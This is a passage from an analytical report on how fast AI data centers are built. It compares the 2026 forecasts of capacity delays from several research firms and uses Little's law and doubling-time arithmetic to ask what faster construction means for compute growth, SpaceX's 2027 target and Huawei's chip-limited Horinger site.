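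| Ansar and colleagues | Physical construction, without the wait for power | 18 to 24 months | Not stated | Marex |

Epoch's range updates the 1 to 3.6 years it gave in November 2025. None of the sites compared above had reached a gigawatt then, so their build times all relied on forecast end dates. Colossus II has since reached a gigawatt in 13 to 16 months. New Carlisle took about two years to reach 800 megawatts of IT power, or roughly a gigawatt with cooling. Abilene took 27 to 29 months, if its later buildings use as much power for cooling as Epoch estimates for the first two. The upper end will rise as slower sites such as Prometheus pass a gigawatt.

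Epoch also deliberately leaves out ordinary data centers. It tracked 96 of the largest AI sites on 18 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). The owners of these sites can usually pay more than a typical developer to get equipment and workers quickly.

SynMax reviewed a much broader sample of 138 projects with a combined 9 gigawatts, about 82 percent of the capacity added in the United States in 2025, and found that the median build had become five months shorter. It does not give the median itself, but readers can work it out from the forecasts in SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*. For all three buildings with a dated first structure, SynMax's median completion date is exactly 413 days after that structure's date. For a fourth building, where crews had only cleared the land, it is 639 days, or 21 months, after clearing. If 413 days is the new median,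 the old one was about 18 or 19 months, and the median build time fell by roughly a quarter.

This may overstate the improvement. SynMax left extreme delays and Meta's tents out of its median. It also chose projects by the year they were due, so it missed slow projects that started at the same time but were due later.

The evidence is weaker for SynMax's finding that large campuses are no longer slower to build than small sites, because large campuses made up 94 percent of the sample. If that is a share of projects, the comparison included only eight or nine smaller sites.

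Sightline's range probably differs from that of Ansar and colleagues mainly because they start counting at different points. SynMax's 14 months from the first structure falls within Sightline's range, and its 21 months from land clearing falls within the range from Ansar and colleagues. SemiAnalysis puts the full wait, from land purchase to delivery, at more than four years in some cases.

### The claim that half of 2026 capacity would be late

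*Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 24 February 2026) reported that Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 to be unfinished at the end of the year. Sightline was tracking 777 large data centers. About 140 of them, with 16 gigawatts of capacity, were due in 2026, but only 5 gigawatts were under construction. Sightline knew of only nine cancellations, and it told Axios that the industry had added a record of nearly 6 gigawatts in 2025 and was on track to add more in 2026.

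Sightline forecast that only 30 to 50 percent of the 16 gigawatts would be delayed, although 11 gigawatts, or 69 percent, showed no sign of construction. For the forecast to hold, builders would have had to start and finish 3 to 6 of those 11 gigawatts in ten months, faster than Sightline's own typical build time. Sightline may have assumed that it had missed some construction already under way.

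The claim became simpler and more alarming as other outlets repeated it. On 1 April, Bloomberg reported that nearly half of the US projects planned for 2026 were likely to be delayed or canceled, according to Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026). Bloomberg's data also came from Sightline, which expected about 12 gigawatts in the United States and counted the same 5 gigawatts as under construction. Latitude Media (2026) explains that the 5 gigawatts could appear in both the global and US counts because most of the world's construction was in the United States. TechSpot (2026) then applied the global 16 gigawatts to the United States alone.

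Later reports mostly repeated the same estimate rather than confirming it independently. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, attributes the 30 to 50 percent estimate to Currence, a firm whose figures (777 projects, 16 gigawatts and 5 gigawatts) match Sightline's from February. In October, Action News Jax ran *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), an article from the rigging company ProLift. Its headline included "nearly half of all planned projects" but gave no year.

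The Oxford paper cites Sightline for the claim about half of the 2026 projects, so it is not independent evidence either. In its own comparison of four markets, builders delivered between 38 and 70 percent of the expected capacity. Some of these shares are low because of how the paper calculates them. One European figure compares nine months of deliveries with a full-year forecast. The Asian figure compares deliveries in 2024 with the average annual growth expected through 2030, which would be too high for an early year if growth speeds up.

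Two other estimates do seem independent. The investment bank Jefferies found in June that builders had started only about half of the US capacity due in 2026, according to ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026). In April, the Financial Times used SynMax's satellite data to report that about 40 percent of projects due in 2026 would be more than three months late. The companies denied this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

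### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

SemiAnalysis replied on 18 June in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), arguing that Sightline missed most of the construction and counted many projects that were never going to open in 2026. By its satellite-based estimate, just two of the largest cloud companies had more than 5 gigawatts under construction for themselves. It also writes that in six months its forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1 percent for data centers that large North American cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for space that developers lease out.

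They accept that some projects are late and divide the delays into three kinds.

- New developers announce projects on unrealistic schedules. Energy Abundance promised the first 300 megawatts of a 5-gigawatt "Data City" for 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Cloudburst planned only 50 megawatts for 2026 in San Marcos, Texas, yet some public trackers listed the whole 1.2-gigawatt campus for that year.
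- Real projects take longer than planned. In March 2025, the developer DataOne set out to build the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using prefabricated parts. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, it took 10 or 11.
- Permits or local opposition hold up well-funded projects. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver a New Mexico campus, which STACK Infrastructure is developing, in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects 2029, because the gas pipeline for the site can't avoid a full federal review.

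Sightline's figures support the charge that it missed a lot of construction. It counted nearly 6 gigawatts of additions worldwide in 2025, while SynMax counted about 11 in the United States alone. Differences in how the two measure power are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The charge that many announcements are speculative is also well founded. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached the construction stage, although some may not have been due to start.

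The stable forecast is weaker evidence, because a forecast can stay the same and still be wrong. SemiAnalysis also sells the model it is defending, and it dismisses competing estimates as "vibe-coded" without showing that Sightline's was. The two firms disagree less than the headline suggests, because both expect much of the capacity announced for 2026 to arrive later. SemiAnalysis, however, never counted most of it as 2026 capacity.

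### How 2026 turned out

The best evidence so far comes from a test that SynMax ran on its own forecasts. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* starts from a list dated 8 September 2025, on which 168 projects with a combined 11 gigawatts were due by 30 June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts of that capacity arrived on time. But about 10 gigawatts came online across the market, because another 5.3 gigawatts came from projects that were not on the list in September. (The two parts add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because SynMax rounded it.)

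Half of the listed capacity was late, but the market still got about 90 percent of the total. The headlines were roughly right about individual projects but wrong to treat their delays as an equal shortfall in total construction. SemiAnalysis was right that the industry as a whole was not far behind. The close match in the total was partly luck, because projects missing from the old list happened to make up for the late ones.

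Some of the delays were predictable. Twelve projects on the list had dates earlier than SynMax's most optimistic estimate, and 11 of them missed those dates. The slips in this group averaged 282 days.

Full-year counts for 2026 will not be available until 2027. In April, SynMax expected around 200 US projects to open in 2026 with about 10 gigawatts of capacity, compared with the more than 30 gigawatts claimed for nearly 600 projects that year. On that forecast, two thirds of the claimed capacity would be late, but the total opened would still be close to that of 2025.

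Other data show continued growth. Vincent's *CBRE* (2026) reports that the main North American markets had 10.9 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026, up from 6.9 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to the CBRE figures in the Oxford paper. Only 1.4 percent of the space was vacant, so customers were taking nearly everything that builders finished. ConstructConnect's *Data Center Report* (2026) puts the value of US data center projects started by September at $84.1 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. These projects will mostly add capacity after 2026.

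### Have the fast methods spread?

A record would be a leading indicator if other builders soon adopted the methods behind it. SynMax's five-month improvement shows that ordinary builds have become faster since Colossus 1, but it is weak evidence that copying xAI made them faster. SynMax starts counting at the first structure, which mostly excludes the benefit of reusing a shell, and stops when construction is complete, whether or not the site has power. It attributes the improvement to standardized modular designs, closer control over suppliers, and temporary structures such as Meta's tents.

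Reusing existing building shells has spread the least of these practices. Of the builders compared above, only xAI did it, and it has since moved on to new construction. Suitable buildings are also becoming harder to find as projects grow. According to ConstructConnect, the average US data center started in 2026 has 701,000 square feet, up from 454,400 in 2025. The 2026 average is about 90% of the size of the Electrolux factory in Memphis.

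On-site power is spreading much faster, at least in plans. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) cites a count by Global Energy Monitor, a research group, of 189 gigawatts of gas generation planned for data center sites by mid-2026, roughly double the amount six months earlier. Currence found that projects relying wholly or partly on their own power made up fewer than 10 percent of announced sites but nearly half of the announced capacity. Much of this may never be built, and the gas count's author called it "nearly impossible" to tell which proposals are realistic.

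Turbines are the main limit. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that several major equipment makers, including GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Electric, are booked for three to four years on their main lines. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place in the queue. The developers in New Mexico wrote in their permit application that their choice of turbine model would depend on what they could buy. xAI got its mobile turbines when fewer companies were looking for them, and those it keeps in Southaven are unavailable to others. Copying xAI also became legally riskier after the October ruling against its trailer-mounted turbines.

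Prefabrication is the easiest method to copy, because a factory can keep making the parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that it went from an edge case to standard practice in the United States in about a year. It also reduces the need for on-site electricians and other skilled workers, who are scarce. The New Jersey project shows how much time it can save. The shell went up very fast, but deliveries were late and installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer than planned. Even so, 10 or 11 months for 50 megawatts is quick for a new building by a developer with no previous US data center.

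Local opposition could slow all of these methods. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026, only 14 percent of Americans said they would support a data center in their community, according to the Warrington College of Business. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums on new data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the bans in force cover places with almost nothing planned. Their argument holds for capacity due in 2026 but is less reassuring for later years, because projects are easier to stop before construction begins. On-site gas plants can increase opposition. In New Mexico, regulators received about 7,155 comments on the proposed turbines and ordered a public hearing. A month later, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells instead.

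## What build times tell forecasts of compute growth

By SynMax's count, the typical US data center finished in 2025 took about a quarter less time to build than before. But the amount of capacity the industry finishes each year depends on much more than construction, so cutting build times by a quarter won't necessarily raise it by a third.

### Build time and yearly completions

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the two. It applies to anything that enters a system, spends time there and leaves, such as customers in a shop. For data centers, it is

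capacity under construction = capacity completed per year × average build time in years.

If an industry keeps 12 gigawatts under construction and each project takes two years, it completes 12 ÷ 2 = 6 gigawatts a year. If the build time halves and the industry still keeps 12 gigawatts under construction, completions double to 12 gigawatts a year.

To keep 12 gigawatts under construction, however, companies now have to start 12 gigawatts of projects every year instead of 6, and find the chips, power equipment, workers and money for them. If they keep starting 6 gigawatts a year, completions rise to 12 gigawatts for one year, as the last slow projects and the first fast ones finish together, and then fall back to 6. The industry keeps the extra 6 gigawatts of capacity but adds capacity no faster than before.

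A shortage of any one input also caps completions. If chipmakers can supply only 7 gigawatts a year, completions stay at 7 gigawatts a year, however fast the buildings go up. If companies keep 12 gigawatts of projects open, the average project takes 12 ÷ 7 = 1.7 years, so a building that needs one year of work spends more than eight months waiting for chips. Similarly, Meta's tents in Ohio are finished but still waiting for power from their gas plants.

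Faster building doesn't save much labor either if the speed comes from larger crews. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts the workforce at the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site at more than 5,000. If 5,000 people worked there for two years, each gigawatt took about 8,300 worker-years. Completing 6 gigawatts a year would then take 50,000 workers and completing 12 would take 100,000, whatever the build time. (The 5,000 may be a peak, in which case both numbers are too high.)

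Little's law can also be used to check published counts of capacity under construction. SynMax reports that the United States completed 11 gigawatts in 2025, with a median build time of about 14 months, which implies that roughly 13 gigawatts were under construction at any time. The true figure is probably higher, since slow projects pull the average build time above the median. A count far below 13 gigawatts most likely misses some sites or excludes projects due in later years.

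### Why faster building moves the curve only once

The example above assumes a steady industry, but AI construction is growing quickly. Suppose instead that project starts double every D months and that every project takes L months. Whatever the industry completes in month t, it started L months earlier, so

completions(t) = S × 2^((t − L) ÷ D),

where S is the rate of starts in month zero. If builders cut the build time by x months, completions at every later date are 2^(x ÷ D) times as high as they would have been. The date t does not appear in that factor, so the gain is the same in every later year. The whole curve moves x months earlier and keeps its growth rate.

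If capacity doubles every seven months, cutting build times by a year multiplies capacity at a given date by 2^(12 ÷ 7), or about 3.3. This is a one-time gain equal to one year of growth.

| Time saved on every project | Gain if capacity doubles every 7 months | Every 9 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 5 months | 1.6× | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 2.5× | 2.3× |
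| 24 months | 10.8× | 6.3× | 5.3× |

The last row shows the most that an industry with two-year builds could gain from building faster, because build time would then be zero. Two more years of the existing trend would give the same gain.

Forecasters are most likely to go wrong while build times are still falling. If build times fall by a year over a two-year period, capacity goes through three years of growth in two. With a seven-month doubling time, capacity would seem to grow 5.9-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. A forecaster who extended the trend from those two years would badly overestimate later growth.

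The calculation assumes that starts grow at the same rate whatever the build time, that every project gets the saving, and that suppliers can deliver everything earlier. It also assumes that a project finished a year sooner contains chips as good as those it would have had a year later. This is usually wrong, because building faster doesn't make better chips available sooner. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven, mostly because of better chips. Faster construction brings forward only the power capacity, so finishing a year sooner multiplies the computing capacity available at a given date by about 2.3, not 3.3.

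Overstating the time saved also distorts the forecast. SpaceX's 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus II becomes 233 days when counted from land clearing. A forecaster who took 91 days as the full build time would shift the power curve 142 days too early and expect almost 40 percent too much power at every later date.

### When faster building does change the growth rate

Build time has a lasting effect on growth if companies need the results of one round of construction before they can pay for the next. Suppose that they put all their revenue from computing into new capacity, and that each gigawatt earns back its cost in a year once it is running. If the build time is L years, the continuous growth rate g satisfies

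g = e^(−g × L).

Growth is about 1.5-fold a year with a build time of two years, 1.8-fold with one year, and 2.2-fold with four months. Here, faster building raises the growth rate itself because companies get their money back sooner and can reinvest it more often.

SpaceX may be close to this situation. Ontiveros and colleagues write that it can offer large amounts of computing capacity within three to five months and charge $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt per year, which "pays back the capex in less than a year". But they put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion, which the rent would take 12 to 20 months to cover, even without counting running costs. The high end of the price range is realistic. Google's contract, at $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, works out to roughly $50 billion per gigawatt per year if each GPU draws as much power as those in SpaceX's second Colossus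 II cluster.

At $3 per GPU-hour, which Ontiveros and colleagues call a conservative rental price, renting a gigawatt of GPUs costs about $12 billion a year. SpaceX's customers are paying up to four times as much, largely to get their chips soon. If every builder could deliver in four months, nobody would pay extra for speed, so fast building should raise one company's growth more than the industry's. SpaceX also can't count on a full year of this income, because Google and Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice.

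The rest of the industry does not yet depend on its own revenue in this way. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that investment by five of the largest cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, so they increasingly need outside money. But Epoch's August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, depends heavily on a similar loop, in which investors pay for larger AI systems in steps and wait to see the returns on each step. Its input is the lead time from planning a new AI model to deploying it, including the time to build any data center the model needs. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's computing hardware was then worth over $15 billion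 and growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

Epoch does not spell out the arithmetic, but a simple calculation reproduces the five-year delay. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 yearly steps of 2.2-fold each. Over those steps the lead time rises by 1.8 years, so the average step waits an extra 0.9 years, and

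5.3 × 0.9 = 4.8 years.

If investors instead committed the money for every step in advance, the waits would overlap and the delay would be only the final 1.8 years. The table applies both versions to milder assumptions. Epoch's main estimate was that lead times would grow by eight months per tenfold increase, not a year, and it also considered four months plausible.

| Added lead time per tenfold increase | Delay if each step waits for the last | Delay if investors commit in advance |
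|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |
| 8 months | 3.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 12 months | 4.9 years | 1.8 years |

If each step starts only after the previous one finishes, every extra month of lead time per tenfold increase delays the trillion-dollar cluster by about five months. Investors' behavior matters even more, because it changes the delay by a factor of 2.7.

Epoch treated the 122-day build of Colossus as an exception to its estimate of one to two years for a data center of that size. Even if such speed became normal, it would shorten only some of the lead times. At investments of around $300 billion, Epoch expected chipmakers to need new factories, which take four to five years to build, so a data center built quickly would then have to wait for its chips.

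There is little sign of a slowdown so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The forecast mainly concerns much larger investments, so it could still prove right, but its starting rate of 2.2-fold now looks too low.

### Growth of the largest sites

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data center had doubled about every seven months since Colossus opened in August 2024. The estimate comes from a line fitted to ten record-setting points. When Epoch varied the sizes and dates of the sites within their likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling time of five to ten months.

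An earlier paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, found slower growth, with the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubling every nine months as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Shorter builds alone could make a nine-month doubling time look like a seven-month one. If builds became five months shorter over a period of 22 months, as SynMax's figures suggest they might have, the record would go through 27 months of growth in that time, which is three doublings, or one every 7.3 months.

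This is a good reason not to assume that the underlying growth rate has risen, though it doesn't prove that faster building caused the difference. SynMax measured ordinary projects, not record ones, the two studies define their sites differently, and a nine-month doubling time lies within Epoch's range.

The largest site is also a poor guide to the world's total computing capacity. At the end of March 2026 it held about 3 percent of the capacity that chipmakers had sold through 2025, so it could grow faster than the total for years. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A total can't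 keep growing faster than the additions to it, so its growth should fall toward 2.5-fold a year. It may already have done so, since Epoch's latest single-year figure is 2.6-fold. Chip sales are a better basis for forecasting total capacity than either the largest site or the fastest build.

Epoch also expects growth in the record to pause. In June it projected that Colossus II would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and that no site would be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight site in Texas would then reach 2 million, followed by a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana with 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch calls this a return to trend, but extending its fitted line to January 2028 gives about 5.3 million, which would put Hyperion around four months behind the trend. From July 2026 to January 2028, the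 projected record doubles only about every ten months.

Epoch can make such a projection because most large sites are visible long before they open. If every build takes two years, anything due to open in the next 18 months is already visible as cleared land. If a build takes eight months, a site that opens in a year may not exist yet. Colossus II has already grown beyond the June projection, most likely because of Minihard. As builds get faster, lists of known projects predict growth less reliably, so forecasters have to depend more on orders for chips and turbines.

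### SpaceX's target of 10 gigawatts in 2027

Musk told investors in August 2026 that SpaceX "conservatively" aimed to add 6 to 8 gigawatts in 2027 and might add well over 10. On its October earnings call, the company said it was confident of adding 10 gigawatts, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call. Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to have about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, so adding 10 would multiply its capacity by six in one year.

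They still consider the target realistic. They point to xAI's speed in Memphis and Southaven, say they have found enough suitable sites and generating equipment, and expect Nvidia to help finance the chips. They acknowledge that a 10-gigawatt year "will be a different story", because SpaceX would have to search the whole country for land with gas and easy permits. Their forecast is a little ambiguous, since they write both of 10 gigawatts in a single year and of "about 10GW by year-end 2027". If the second figure is a total, reaching it would require adding only 8 gigawatts.

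Little's law gives outsiders a way to check on progress. If new sites take 233 days, as the first cluster at Colossus II did, SpaceX would need an average of

10 × 233 ÷ 365 = 6.4 gigawatts

under construction throughout 2027. Even with a build time of five months, it would need more than 4. If satellite images show much less than that by the spring, the company will almost certainly miss the target.

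Cost is the best reason to doubt that SpaceX could build 10 gigawatts in a year. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $500 billion, or $125 billion a quarter. SpaceX planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter of 2026, and at that rate it could build about 3 gigawatts a year. Its revenue in the third quarter was $14.6 billion. Even 6 gigawatts would mean doubling its spending. Nvidia could let SpaceX pay later, so that spending trailed construction, but someone would still bear the risk that customers leave.

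Power equipment may be just as hard to get. Dwarkesh Podcast estimated in 2025 that the three largest makers of gas turbines would deliver about 100 gigawatts over five years. Unless it used smaller turbines, engines or fuel cells, SpaceX would need half of the three makers' combined output in a typical year, and many of their turbines already have buyers.

Chip supply seems less likely to be the limit. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 10 gigawatts would run about 5 million GB300s, equivalent to 12.5 million H100s. That is more than half of the AI computing capacity chipmakers had sold worldwide through 2025, but only about 15 percent of what they would sell in 2027 if recent sales growth continues. SemiAnalysis has also reported an order for 5 to 10 gigawatts of chips.

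Musk's earlier schedule for Colossus II is also a reason for caution. He promised 1.5 gigawatts by April 2026, but Epoch's estimates put the site near that level, including cooling, only in late November. On this evidence, SpaceX will probably add several gigawatts in 2027 but fall short of 10. A shortfall would not mean it had become slower at building any one site.

### Huawei's Horinger site and the supply of chips

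Construction speed matters little when chips are scarce, as shown by the data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is one of the largest AI data centers in China, yet it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus II.

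Huawei's Horinger site was slow to build, but Huawei could not have matched Colossus II even with instant construction, because it had too few chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the land clearing to 8 October 2023 and the first working building to 11 June 2025, 612 days later. The site passed 100 megawatts of IT power after 947 to 1,045 days, about as long as Microsoft took in Wisconsin. The main chip at Horinger, Huawei's Ascend 910C, does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so matching Colossus II would have taken roughly 1.5 million of them. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 across all its customers, and about 11 percent of those had already gone to Horinger.

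One of the buildings may have stood waiting for equipment. It was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but Epoch did not find it operating until May 2026, 442 days later. Epoch usually allows 150 days. The missing cooling towers may explain part of the delay, so the delay is only weak evidence of a chip shortage.

The national figures are better evidence. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing capacity than Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. US export controls limit Huawei's access to advanced manufacturing and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data. Epoch AI expects this memory to be the main limit until about 2028, when each chip's performance will start to matter more.

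Land, buildings and electricity are much easier to find in China than chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers there, compared with 56 in the United States, and list "100MW in 12 months" among their findings. That would be faster than any of the conventional greenfield sites compared earlier. At that pace, Huawei could open its buildings sooner, but it would fill them with chips that would otherwise have gone to another site, so China's total computing capacity would hardly change.

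DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has the same problem with a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips there, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can make.

Other places are short of electricity. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes a report in which the International Energy Agency identifies power grids, not chips, as the bottleneck. A forecaster should therefore start with the scarcest input in the country concerned, because a shorter build time adds capacity only as far as that input allows.

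### What a record does establish

A record build time shows that a build of that size can be done that quickly under the same conditions. At Colossus 1, xAI had 100 megawatts running within 110 to 156 days of the first visible work. It used an existing building, rented generators and chips that Nvidia had almost certainly set aside. The physical minimum under those conditions may be shorter, but until another builder is faster, the record is a sensible lower bound for build times in a forecast.

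The bound applies only to similar projects. It is not evidence that a builder without a shell or generators could match it, or that one company could repeat it at ten sites at once. The bound also depends on the project's size. Colossus II took 13 to 16 months to go from land clearing to a gigawatt of facility power, the fastest of the US sites that Epoch has timed. A company that promises a gigawatt on a new site in less than a year is promising to beat that time, and a forecaster should ask what advantage it has that xAI lacked.
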